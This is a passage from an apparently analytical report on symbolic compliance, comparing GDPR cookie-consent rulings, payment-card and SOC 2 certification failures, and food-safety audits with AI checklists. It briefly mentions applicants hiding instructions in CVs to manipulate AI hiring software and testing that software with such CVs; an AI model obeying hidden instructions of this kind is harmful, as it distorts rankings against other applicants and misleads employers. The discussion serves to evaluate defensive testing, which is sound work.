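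The limit of ten creates a different problem, because companies that work from the list have little reason to look beyond it. If OWASP had ranked the risks by incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the 2026 edition, and some vendors would probably have stopped testing for it even though the attack still worked. The list also ranks risks across all kinds of applications, so the most serious risk to a particular product may rank low or be missing. For hiring software, one of the most serious risks is discrimination, which has no entry of its own because OWASP's lists are about security. A vendor can therefore truthfully say it has addressed all ten risks even if its software puts women forward at 70 per cent of the rate for men.

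## Symbolic compliance and the GDPR consent framework

OWASP warned people not to treat its web list as a standard, but they did anyway. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a higher-stakes version of this process, in which courts come to accept companies' own practices as the meaning of a law. She called it legal endogeneity because part of the law's content then comes from inside the organisations it regulates.

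### How company practice becomes law

Edelman developed the theory from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate but doesn't specify what they must do to comply. Employers wanted to show they were doing something, so they wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal-opportunity offices and set up internal complaint procedures.

Personnel managers and lawyers then spread these structures from company to company. They presented the structures in professional journals and at conferences as legal requirements, and often exaggerated the risk of not having them. They also treated legal rights as management problems, so a company might handle an employee's discrimination complaint as a personality clash.

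In the last step, judges who see a complaint procedure in case after case may begin to regard it as the mark of a fair employer. Each ruling that treats it that way gives other employers more reason to adopt one. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The result can be symbolic compliance, meaning policies, offices and forms that signal obedience to a law without necessarily achieving its purpose. Edelman accepted that a complaint procedure could be symbolic and still help employees, but a problem arises when a judge doesn't check whether it does.

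Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal rulings on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished judges who merely mentioned a company's structures from judges who deferred to them, inferring that the employer had not discriminated without asking whether the structures worked. Deference became more common over the period, and was most likely when the plaintiffs had little clout and when the judge had to rule on something nobody can observe directly, such as an employer's intentions.

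In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman used the same data and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such structures uncritically. This doesn't prove that deference decided the cases. A judge who already favours the employer may cite its policy as one more reason, and some employers with good procedures probably did discriminate less. The rise in deference may also be partly due to the spread of these structures, which far more employers had in 1999 than in 1965.

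In 1998 the US Supreme Court adopted a version of this reasoning. An employer can defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure. That wording lets judges examine whether the procedure was any good, but whether they do depends on their willingness to ask.

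### Whether privacy offices change conduct

*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) applied Edelman's theory to privacy law. Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy staff and executives at companies that sell compliance products, and attended product demonstrations and webinars. Waldman concluded that "toothless trainings, audits, and paper trails" had come to stand in for privacy itself. Companies read broad legal duties as instructions to reduce their own legal risk, and vendors sold them software that produced the paper trails. OneTrust, which sells one of the AI compliance platforms described earlier, also sells some of the most widely used cookie banners.

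Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), for which they interviewed leading privacy officers in the United States and four European countries. In the United States and Germany, vague law and active regulators had made these officers more powerful, because managers needed someone to judge what regulators and the public would object to next. Where the law set more detailed tasks, privacy officers tended to have less influence on the business. If this is right, the vagueness that starts Edelman's process can also improve conduct, provided that companies fear objections from regulators or the public.

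The weakness of this evidence is that it comes from well-regarded privacy officers describing their own work. When Waldman interviewed engineers and designers for an earlier article, many said privacy played little part in how they built products. Both accounts may be accurate, since a powerful privacy officer can change a company's policy without changing its engineers' daily work.

Employment research offers a better test because its outcomes can be measured. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and compared their diversity programmes with the share of women and Black employees in management. Diversity training and diversity evaluations did least to increase those shares. Making specific people responsible for the result, through a committee or a dedicated member of staff, produced the broadest gains. *Structure, Agency, and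 Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's main book, asks when symbolic structures might be effective. The 2006 results suggest that it helps to make someone responsible for a measurable result, although employers who did so may have been more committed to begin with.

### How the consent framework records a choice

Cookie banners are the best-documented European case of symbolic compliance. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. For targeted advertising, this is usually consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A separate EU law requires consent before a website stores non-essential cookies on a user's device.

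These conditions are hard to meet in real-time bidding, the system behind much online advertising. When someone opens a page, an automatic auction sells the advertising space on it in a fraction of a second. To attract bids, the website sends details that can include the visitor's location, year of birth, interests and device. Hundreds of companies may receive these details, and each needs a legal basis for processing them, but only the website has contact with the visitor.

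IAB Europe, a trade association that directly or indirectly represents about 5,000 companies in digital advertising, wrote the Transparency and Consent Framework to solve this problem. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Decision on the merits 21/2022* (2022) describes how it works:

1. A visitor opens a news site, which loads a consent management platform, the software that shows the banner.
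2. The platform checks whether the visitor's device already holds a record of an earlier choice.
3. If it doesn't, the banner asks the visitor to accept or refuse a standard list of purposes, such as "create a personalised ads profile", and a list of companies.
4. The platform encodes the answers in a string of characters, called the TC String, and stores a cookie on the device.
5. Advertising companies decode the string to find out whether they may use the visitor's data, and for what.

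IAB Europe keeps the list of companies that can take part, which had 953 entries in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Global Vendor List*). A visitor who spent one minute on each company's privacy policy would need almost 16 hours. A website can work with fewer companies, but more bidders generally mean higher prices for its advertising space.

### Why websites took it for compliance

The framework turned a difficult legal question into a technical one. According to IAB Europe's documentation, companies decode the string to determine whether they have "the necessary legal bases" for using somebody's data. An engineer at an advertising company could easily conclude that a positive string was a legal basis, but in its terms IAB Europe expressly refused to guarantee that anyone had collected the consent in accordance with the GDPR.

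Vendors were less careful in how they described the framework. Sirdata, a company in the consent business, published *and confirms the full legality of IAB's TCF*, which describes the framework as a standard that allows companies "to ensure the compliance" of their data processing. A small publisher without a privacy lawyer would have had little reason to doubt that claim.

Websites also needed the string to earn money. *Explaining consent management platform* (Rijo, 2026) puts the European advertising revenue that depends on such signals at €40 billion to €50 billion. Since January 2024 Google has required publishers that use its advertising products to collect European visitors' consent through a certified platform that works with the framework. No law required websites to use the framework, but a website without it could lose most of the bidders for its advertising space.

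### Three rulings on the framework

People in several countries complained about the framework in 2019, and the Belgian regulator took the case because IAB Europe is based in Brussels. The regulator's decision, issued in February 2022 with the approval of the other European authorities concerned, was the first of three rulings.

| Question | Belgian regulator, 2022 | EU Court of Justice, 2024 | Brussels court, 2025 |
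|---|---|---|---|
| Is the TC String personal data? | Yes | Yes, if someone can reasonably link it to a person | Yes |
| Is IAB Europe jointly responsible for it? | Yes | Yes, if the Brussels court confirms the facts | Yes |
| Is IAB Europe also responsible for the auctions that follow? | Yes | Not automatically | No |
| Did IAB Europe break the GDPR? | Yes, fine of €250,000 | Not decided | Yes, for the TC String only, same fine |
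| Do later versions of the framework comply? | Not considered | Not considered | Not considered |

The regulator found that IAB Europe had no legal basis for handling the TC String and told visitors nothing about its own role. It also found that consent obtained through the framework could not justify the advertising that followed, because the purposes were too general and the recipients too numerous for anyone to make an informed choice. Visitors also couldn't withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, because a withdrawal took effect only when a company next read the string.

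IAB Europe required banners to use its standard descriptions of the purposes, and the regulator read this as preventing websites from explaining the advertising companies' interests more clearly. This should worry anyone who writes a checklist because, on that reading, a website that followed the framework exactly would have found it harder to follow the law.

According to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The BE DPA to restore order to the online advertising industry* (2022), the regulator gave IAB Europe two months to present a plan for correcting the faults. It did not ban the framework or rule on real-time bidding as a whole. IAB Europe appealed, and the Brussels court referred two questions to the EU Court of Justice.

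In *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a trade body can share legal responsibility for data it never sees if it sets binding rules on consent, including how members store and share the records, and influences the processing for its own purposes. That responsibility doesn't automatically extend to what others later do with the data. The Court left the judges in Brussels to check the facts and did not decide whether anybody's consent was valid.

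IAB Europe's *CJEU Judgement of 7 March 2024 in TCF Case* (2024) warns that such a broad idea of responsibility will make it harder to develop standards, because every standards body has an interest in being useful to its market. This seems overstated. OWASP publishes a list and has no power over those who use it, so the ruling would not make it responsible for their data. But the ruling gives a trade body a reason to write looser rules and supervise its members less.

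In May 2025 the Brussels court annulled the regulator's decision because of procedural defects and replaced it with its own, which confirmed most of the findings. In the judgment, which a complainant's organisation has published in a rough translation, the Court of Appeal of Brussels (2025) examined how IAB Europe checked that the strings were genuine. IAB Europe validated each platform's software once, before use, which could prevent unreadable or badly formed strings. It did not validate the individual strings, so a company could forge a visitor's consent. IAB Europe's rules prohibited forgery, but the court did not accept this prohibition as a safeguard.

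Both sides claimed to have won. Amnesty International's *Brussels court ruling on tracking-based ads a major win* (2025) treats the judgment as establishing that the consent model behind tracking-based advertising is incompatible with EU privacy law. Sirdata announced that the judgment confirmed the framework's "full legality", which is wrong, since the court found that IAB Europe had breached a dozen provisions of the GDPR. Amnesty's reading is closer but also goes too far. The court cleared IAB Europe of responsibility for the auctions, so it did not need to decide whether each website's visitors had validly consented to them. Hogan Lovells' *EU digital advertising* notes that the court did not directly address the responsibilities of the other companies. Freshfields' *Brussels Market Court clarifies GDPR roles in AdTech* (2025) advises those companies that taking part in the framework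 doesn't guarantee that they comply.

The judgment also covered only version 2.0, which IAB Europe had replaced in 2023. In January 2026 the same court annulled the regulator's approval of IAB Europe's plan for correcting the faults. According to IAB Europe (2026), the regulator had assumed too wide a responsibility and had not let IAB Europe comment before deciding, so the regulator must now decide again. More than six years after the first complaints, no court had ruled whether the version websites were using complied with the GDPR.

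### What researchers found behind the banners

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) searched the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK and collected the banner designs of the five most popular consent platforms from 680 of them. They checked the designs against three minimal conditions from European law: the visitor must actively consent, refusing everything must be as easy as accepting everything, and the banner must contain no pre-ticked boxes. Only 11.8 per cent of the 680 sites met all three.

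They also ran an experiment with 40 people, in which removing the "reject all" button from the first page of a banner raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but a field study with more than 80,000 visitors, summarised in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), also found that highlighting and preselecting options had a strong effect. A website can therefore obtain valid-looking consent records from many people who would have refused if the banner had made refusal easy.

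Célestin Matte, Nataliia Bielova and Cristiana Santos examined consent records in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (2020). They visited 28,257 European websites and found 1,426 with banners built on IAB Europe's framework. On 141 of these, the banner registered consent before the visitor had made any choice. They tested 560 sites more thoroughly and found at least one suspected violation on 54 per cent of them. The most common was preselected options, which they found on 236 sites. On 27 sites, the banner recorded consent after the visitor had explicitly refused.

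That last number is fairly reassuring about the framework's engineering, because the great majority of platforms recorded refusals correctly. The problems lay mostly in how the banners presented the choice, which the string doesn't capture, and in what happened afterwards. In 2024 Ahmed Bouhoula and colleagues at ETH Zurich used software to operate the banners on about 97,000 websites popular in the EU and classify the cookies that appeared. Of the sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4 per cent probably collected data from visitors who had refused. Recording a refusal correctly evidently doesn't stop the tracking, although not all of these sites used IAB Europe's framework and the software will have misclassified some cookies.

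News sites did worst on the broadest measure. In *Circumvention by design*, Soe, Nordberg and colleagues (2020) examined the consent banners of 300 news outlets by hand and found manipulative design in 297 of them.

| Study | Websites | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues | 680 in the UK, five platforms | Failing any of three legal conditions | 88.2% |
| Matte and colleagues | 560 using IAB Europe's framework | At least one suspected violation | 54% |
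| Soe and colleagues | 300 news outlets | Any manipulative design | 99% |
| Bouhoula and colleagues | Those with a way to refuse, among about 97,000 | Probable data collection after refusal | 65.4% |

The percentages differ mainly because the researchers counted different things, so they don't form a trend. They also reflect the researchers' own reading of the law rather than a court's finding, and a regulator might be more lenient about, say, the colour of a button.

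Under a newer design, visitors must accept tracking or pay for access. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining consented data* that such sites record 99.9 per cent consent, against "real" consent of between 0.16 and 7 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, because someone who dislikes tracking may still prefer it to paying. But a regulator can infer almost nothing from a 99.9 per cent rate about what visitors want, just as Ontario's near-perfect completion rates were little guide to what surgical teams did.

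Self-reports have the same weakness elsewhere in privacy law. After the EU's top court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States in 2020, *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* compared the privacy policies of more than 2,500 apps with the data transfers the apps made and found discrepancies. This suggests that studies based on companies' own reports understate how often companies break the law.

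Direct enforcement has had some effect. The French regulator fined Google €150 million, 600 times IAB Europe's fine, for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept, and in 2022 Google added a "reject all" button for European users. The regulator examined the banner that visitors saw and did not need to decide whether Google followed any framework. But the European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concludes that much innovation in online advertising has drifted away from the aims of EU privacy law, and that wider use of AI could make this worse.

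### Codes and certificates that regulators approve first

The GDPR has its own procedure for industry-written rules, which IAB Europe's framework had not been through when websites adopted it. A trade association can draft a code of conduct, but a data protection authority has to approve it, and if the code covers several countries, the authorities must first give a joint opinion. A body accredited by a regulator then monitors the companies that sign up. Regulators also approve the criteria for certification. A certificate lasts at most three years and doesn't reduce the company's own responsibility for complying with the GDPR.

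Under the GDPR, following an approved code or holding a certificate counts as one element in showing compliance. This is weaker than the AI Act's presumption of conformity, because the company still has to show that it complies.

Uptake has been slow. Regulators did not approve the first cross-border codes, both for cloud services, until 2021, three years after the GDPR took effect. The first certification scheme valid throughout the EU, Europrivacy, followed in October 2022. By then IAB Europe's framework had been in use for more than four years. Companies could get immediate access to advertisers by using that framework, whereas the official route required years of negotiation for a modest legal benefit. After the 2022 decision, IAB Europe said it had always intended to submit its framework for approval as a code of conduct.

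Earlier approval would have let regulators object to the standard wording before it appeared on thousands of websites, but it would not have solved the problem of forged strings unless the monitoring body had looked for them.

### Consent and robustness

AI checklists are in a weaker position than cookie banners in one respect. A well-designed consent form can produce real compliance, because when a visitor understands the request and freely agrees, the click itself creates the permission that the law requires. Robustness depends on how software behaves, so a hiring vendor can't make its software better at ignoring hidden instructions in a CV by filling in a form.

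An AI system's behaviour is easier to test from outside than a website visitor's understanding. An authority can send hiring software 1,000 CVs with hidden instructions and count how many change the ranking. Researchers could not observe whether visitors understood what 953 companies would do with their data, so they counted buttons and pre-ticked boxes instead. AI regulators would therefore have less excuse than privacy regulators for relying so heavily on paperwork.

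The Brussels court objected to checking software only once, before use. The same objection applies to a hiring vendor that tests its model before release but never examines the rankings it later produces for real employers.

Edelman's findings are a warning for the courts that will hear claims about AI. A rejected applicant usually has little power and no access to the software, while the vendor can produce a certificate, a toolkit report and a completed checklist. A judge can examine selection rates when the claim is about unequal results, but intent can't be observed, and American judges who have had to rule on it have been more inclined to trust the employer's paperwork. As federal agencies retreat from disparate impact, more applicants may have to prove intent.

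## Cybersecurity certification and breaches at certified companies

Misplaced trust in a certificate is easier to detect in cybersecurity because criminals constantly attack certified companies and large thefts usually become public. With a cookie banner, a regulator can only guess whether a website visitor understood it.

### The payment-card standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to every business that stores, processes or transmits card data. The PCI Security Standards Council maintains it. Five card brands (American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa) founded the council in 2006 and share equally in owning and governing it. The card brands enforce the standard by contract. According to *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020), a shop must show its bank that it complies, or it can lose the account through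 which it takes cards. The bank must show the same to the card brands to remain a member.

The version they studied has 12 broad requirements and 79 more detailed items, many of them concrete. For example, a shop may not keep the short security code printed on a customer's card, must hide most of the card number when it displays an order, and must change the default passwords on its software. Anyone with access to the shop's database could check in minutes whether it keeps security codes, but nobody could check that quickly whether an AI system has the "appropriate" level of cybersecurity that the AI Act requires.

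The scrutiny a business gets depends mainly on how many card payments it takes. Every business fills in a questionnaire and has a scanning company probe its website from outside every quarter. Only businesses that take more than about 6 million payments a year always need an on-site audit by a Council-approved assessor, and most small shops never get a visit.

To test the scanning companies, Rahaman and colleagues built a fake online shop with 35 security flaws, 29 of which a scanner could detect from outside. They ordered scans, fixed only the flaws each company required them to fix, and counted the flaws that remained when the shop passed.

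| Scanner | Approved by the Council | Price per year | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 | 21 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 (same technology) | Yes | $2,995 and $495 | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | No | $236 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $804 | 7 | 25 |

Even the best of the six scanners passed an online shop with seven flaws that the rules require it to fix. None of them detected that the login page was vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form. This type of attack has long been on OWASP's list of web security risks. More expensive scanners were not reliably better, and some scanning companies forbid customers to publish comparisons. A shop that only wants to satisfy its bank also has little reason to pay for a scanner that finds more flaws.

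The researchers then ran a less intrusive scan on 1,203 real online shops and found that 86 per cent had at least one fault that should have disqualified them. They didn't study on-site audits, which are more thorough, but two of the best-known thefts of card data happened at companies that assessors had recently validated as compliant.

### Heartland and Target

Heartland Payment Systems, one of the largest American payment processors, handled card payments for about 250,000 business locations. It passed its PCI DSS assessment in April 2008. In January 2009 it announced that thieves had planted software that captured card data as transactions went through its systems. A spokesman told CU Times (2009) that the software "unfortunately made it past our firewall".

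Visa quickly took Heartland off its list of compliant companies and planned to keep it on probation for two years after it was recertified, according to Electronic Payments International. Fox Rothschild's *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009) reports that Heartland regained its validation within months. The company later agreed to a settlement of up to $60 million with the banks that had issued Visa cards. Card brands can evidently use contracts to punish a company faster than most regulators do, but only after a theft.

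Target, the American retailer, told the Senate that assessors had certified its systems "as recently as September 2013". *The Target Data Breach* (Weiss and Miller, 2014) reports that thieves took about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers that November and December. They got in through a small heating and air-conditioning contractor with weak security. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) concluded that Target had missed several chances to stop them, including automated warnings it apparently didn't respond to. Target eventually reported costs of $248 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*. The trade publication Digital Transactions noted that Target had joined a growing list of companies that reported a breach less than a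 year after passing an inspection.

### Whether a compliant company has ever had a breach

According to a 2009 blog post, *Visa Security Summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland*, Visa repeatedly maintained that no company had been compliant at the time of its breach, and that passing an assessment was only a first step. This makes some sense, because a company can pass an assessment and misconfigure its firewall two months later.

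Visa's claim can become impossible to disprove. If compliance means having a firewall that keeps thieves out, any theft proves that the company wasn't compliant, and the claim is true by definition. *Three processors breached, all claim to have been compliant* (2009) reports that the blogger asked the Council in February 2009 whether a company whose firewall had failed could ever count as compliant, and had received only an automatic acknowledgement by late March.

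The claim is also very hard to disprove if investigators search the whole standard after a breach until they find a failing. If a company meets each of the 79 items 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all of them at once only 45 per cent of the time. If it meets each item 97 per cent of the time, that falls to 9 per cent. Investigators would find a failing at many companies that had never lost any data. If 86 per cent of all businesses had a disqualifying fault, the same share as among the online shops, ten breached businesses picked at random would all have one about 22 per cent of the time, even if compliance gave no protection.

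A breach does not prove that a company neglected security. Shareholders sued Heartland over its statements that it took security seriously. Hunton's *Class Action Lawsuit Against Heartland Dismissed* reports that the court refused to treat the breach as proof that the statements were false, since a company can put a high emphasis on security and still be breached.

Investigators could still find support for Visa's claim by examining both breached companies and similar companies that had no breach, ideally without knowing which were which. If they found failings at, say, 95 of 100 breached companies and 40 of 100 others, that would suggest compliance helps prevent breaches. They would also need to show that the thieves had used the failings, because an out-of-date training record doesn't explain how malware reached a payment system. The card brands would have to say in advance what would count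 as a breach at a compliant company.

Even if Visa's argument is right, it defends the standard but undermines the certificate. If investigators keep finding that validated companies weren't compliant, a certificate can't be good evidence of compliance, yet it is usually all that a bank or customer sees.

### Why a certified company can still lose data

There are at least three explanations for a breach after certification, and they call for different repairs.

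| Explanation | Heartland | Target | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assessment was a snapshot and the company changed afterwards | Reportedly fell out of compliance after April 2008 | Thieves struck about two months after certification, but no change is known | Check settings continuously |
| The scope left out the weak point | No clear public evidence | The thieves came in through a contractor | Include every connection to the protected systems |
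| The controls didn't address the attack | Malware captured data inside the company's own network | Software raised alarms, but staff apparently didn't act on them | Change the list of controls |

The snapshot explanation fits Heartland less well than it first seems, because the thieves may already have been inside the network when the assessor approved it. The court referred to an attack in 2007. If they were already inside, the assessor missed something, and more frequent assessments of the same quality might have missed it too.

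Heartland's case also points to a gap in the standard, which required encryption for data crossing public networks but not a company's internal ones. The Philadelphia Fed (2010) discusses end-to-end encryption as one remedy, and Heartland became a keen supporter of it. If card data stays encrypted all the way through the processor's network, malware there captures nothing useful.

The contractor's role in the Target breach suggests that the audit's scope was too narrow, but the company gave the Senate no details of the audit, so outsiders can't tell whether the assessor ignored the contractor's access or examined it and found nothing wrong. The ignored alarms are a different problem. An assessor can easily confirm that a company has alarm software, but it is much harder to predict whether anyone will respond to the alarms during the busiest shopping weeks of the year. The current version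 of the standard, 4.0.1, puts more weight on continuous security, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*. This should help with the problem that an audit shows a company's security at only one point in time, but it would do less for a company that already gets good warnings and doesn't read them.

### Cyber Essentials

The most encouraging evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, a much shorter list that the UK government launched in 2014 after developing it with industry and standards bodies. It has five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, control over who can access what, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. Suppliers need the certificate to bid for some government contracts. For the basic version, a company answers questions about its systems and a certification body reviews the answers. A stricter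 version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds hands-on testing.

In 2015, researchers at Lancaster University tested the five Cyber Essentials controls against 200 known software vulnerabilities. The controls fully mitigated 131 of them, or about two thirds, according to *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024). The share of attacks the controls stop may differ, because criminals use some vulnerabilities constantly and others never.

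Badva and colleagues therefore studied real breaches, using a security company's reports on 50 incidents, 45 of which had enough detail. For each of the 45, they diagrammed the steps that led to the damage and marked where a control could have blocked the attacker. The five controls alone would have been enough to block the attacker at the earliest step in 25 cases. In most of the rest, the company would also have needed something that isn't on the list, such as staff training or monitoring.

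The researchers judged case by case whether the five controls alone would have stopped each attack at its first step. They concluded that the controls would have done so in 12 of the 13 incidents they classed as exploiting software vulnerabilities, but in only one of the 15 they classed as phishing, in which somebody fell for a deceptive message. Both figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers decided after the fact what would have worked and assumed that the controls would work as designed. But the pattern makes sense, since installing an update closes a software flaw, while no setting reliably stops an employee from trusting a convincing email.

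Politicians quote a figure that is more impressive and harder to interpret. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a 2024 speech, the UK cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark said that organisations with the certificate were 92 per cent less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance, and presented this as proof that the scheme works. An earlier official figure was 80 per cent, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024).

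Neither figure comes from an experiment, and companies that choose to get certified are unusual. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in early 2024, out of more than 5 million that could have. The certified organisations may well have been more careful than the others before they applied.

The insurance could also distort the comparison. According to Knowall's *How Cyber Essentials can lower your cyber insurance premiums* (2026), certified businesses with a turnover below £20 million automatically receive £25,000 of cover. Some may forget they have it, or decide that a small loss isn't worth a claim, whereas a business that bought its own insurance probably had a reason to expect trouble.

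If certified companies would have made half as many claims anyway because they are careful, and free cover halved the number again, the controls would still have to cut the remaining claims by 68 per cent to produce the official figure. If each of those two effects cut claims by 70 per cent instead, the controls would have to cut the remaining claims by only about 11 per cent. The true figure could be anywhere in this range or outside it. Insurers could narrow the range by comparing the same companies before and after certification, or by looking only at suppliers that got certified because a customer insisted.

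Together, the insurance figures and the studies of vulnerabilities and breaches make it likely that Cyber Essentials prevents a good share of common attacks, but they don't establish that the share is 92 per cent.

### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001

An employer buying hiring software is more likely to ask for broader documents. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, each company assesses its own security risks and chooses controls to address them.

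A SOC 2 report is an American accountant's opinion on whether a company's controls over customer data are well designed and work. It can cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, examiners never call the result "compliance", although people who sell software for preparing these reports use the word freely. The report is restricted to readers who know enough about the system, so a rejected applicant would have no right to see it.

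A good report is very useful to the employer because it shows which controls the accountant tested, how, and where they failed. But the hiring vendor chooses and pays the accountant, and needs a clean report to close the sale. If the employer only wants a document for its purchasing file, nobody involved has much reason to want a thorough accountant. Experiments on auditors' pay in other industries have tested how much such conflicts of interest matter.

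Software has made the conflict worse. Dozens of companies now sell tools that collect evidence for SOC 2, and some promise results within weeks or hours. Most aren't accounting firms and can't sign the report, so they refer customers to accountants in their networks. An accountant who depends on these referrals risks losing them by being slow or difficult. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, the audit firm that certified Workday, told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms' reports are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". Schellman competes with the cheaper firms and has an interest in criticizing them, but the accounting profession's professional body shares the concern.

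The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) warned in April 2026 about accountants' business ties to tool providers. As Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) summarises the warning, a report is valuable only if the auditor's scope, timing and conclusions stay independent. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA has since advised accountants who periodically review other firms' work that reading a single file is often not enough. If a firm looks risky, reviewers may compare about five files. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical from client to client, the work doesn't meet professional standards.

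An automated tool that connects to the hiring vendor's systems can check every day whether every administrator needs a second login step, which is better evidence than an old screenshot. But when a tool writes the vendor's security policy or the minutes of its risk meeting, those documents don't show that the vendor follows the policy or held the meeting.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 these worries became a public scandal. Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sold software that it said used AI to get companies through SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and similar audits in days. Investors had valued it at $300 million.

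In *Delve*, a post on the publishing site Substack, the anonymous writer Deepdelver accused the company Delve of faking compliance. *The Delve Scandal*, Sherry's article for the business magazine Inc., describes allegations that Delve invented evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place, that hundreds of leaked reports were practically identical, and that the auditors approved them without proper checks.

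Delve denies this. In *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company said that it issues no reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It said that its ready-made minutes and policies were templates for customers to revise, and that reports naturally resemble each other when companies adopt the same controls. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, later apologised to customers and wrote that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve offered free repeat audits, removed some firms from its network and stopped all automation that touched the auditors' work. Kaushik also said the evidence suggested that an attacker, not a genuine whistleblower, had bought the product under false pretences and stolen data for a smear campaign.

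The allegations are unproven, and some people have speculated that a competitor was behind them, but how the documents leaked has little bearing on whether they are genuine. Delve's point about similar reports is fair for descriptions of standard controls. It would be a much weaker defence of identical risk assessments or test results, because two companies rarely have the same risks. By Delve's own account, customers received a draft report to edit before the auditors independently tested the controls. That order is worrying even if every auditor was honest, because it is easier to confirm a finished draft than to write a report from scratch.

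Wispr Flow, a customer that makes dictation software, carried out an internal audit after the post appeared and reported gaps "between policy and implementation". This doesn't settle who is right, because such gaps would be expected even without fraud whenever a company adopts a policy that somebody else wrote. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), companies that relied on flawed certificates may themselves face the legal consequences.

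### Short technical lists and broad attestations

Cyber Essentials sets the same five controls for everyone, while a company seeking a SOC 2 report largely describes its own controls, which an accountant then tests. Two vendors with clean SOC 2 reports may therefore have promised quite different things. Many employers will read only the first page of each report, but they need to read further to see how the promises differ.

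A technical item also describes the state of a machine, so others can retest it. If the hiring vendor claims that its servers have the latest security updates, the employer's own specialist can check this next week with the vendor's permission. Nobody can retest an accountant's judgement that the vendor managed its updates well last year. Evidence is harder to fabricate when the customer can inspect the system as well as the file.

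The fake online shop shows that a testable checklist item helps only if somebody tests it properly. The Council already requires scanning companies to pass a trial on a test system before it approves them, but approved scanners still missed serious flaws. The Council could repeat the trial every year without notice and publish the scores, so that shops could choose a scanner by how well it detects flaws.

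Broad attestations are still useful because a short list can't cover everything that matters. Checking firewall settings wouldn't have shown that Target's staff would overlook a warning, but an auditor might have noticed the problem by tracing a few old alarms from start to finish, if given enough time and independence.

A checklist like Cyber Essentials would protect the hiring vendor's servers and passwords about as well as any other company's. It would do much less to stop applicants who hide instructions in their CVs. That attack is more like phishing than a break-in through an outdated server, because it works by getting the software to follow text it shouldn't.

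## Food-safety limits and audits paid for by suppliers

Food companies have used short technical lists for much longer than computer security teams have, and scientists have measured how much danger some of the listed items remove. Food companies also rely on broad private audits of their suppliers. In 2008 and 2011, auditors gave top ratings to two plants that soon caused deadly outbreaks.

### From astronaut meals to federal law

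When NASA began preparing food for its Gemini missions in the 1960s, its staff tested the finished product and destroyed batch after batch when they found irregularities, according to NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*. Food Safety Magazine reports that manufacturers had to test so much of the food to be sure it was safe that little was left to eat. If one meal in 1,000 is contaminated, a tester has to destroy about 3,000 meals for a 95 per cent chance of finding a bad one.

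In 1963 the Apollo programme began sending its contractors reliability guidelines written mainly for spacecraft hardware. Paul Lachance of NASA and Howard Bauman, a microbiologist at the food company Pillsbury, applied them to food. They looked for every point in production where a hazard could enter, decided how to prevent or remove it, and took frequent measurements there. The method became known as hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP.

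Companies often asked for the rules that made HACCP compulsory. In 1971 two people died of botulism from canned soup, and the canners' trade association petitioned the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for regulation. The FDA asked Pillsbury to train its inspectors and in 1973 applied HACCP rules to low-acid canned food. After an *E. coli* outbreak in 1993, meat and poultry companies lobbied for regulation to win back their customers, and the Department of Agriculture issued a HACCP rule for them in 1996. The FDA also issued HACCP rules for seafood and juice. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 extended similar requirements to the other food producers that must register with the FDA, and these covered the last of those producers in 2018.

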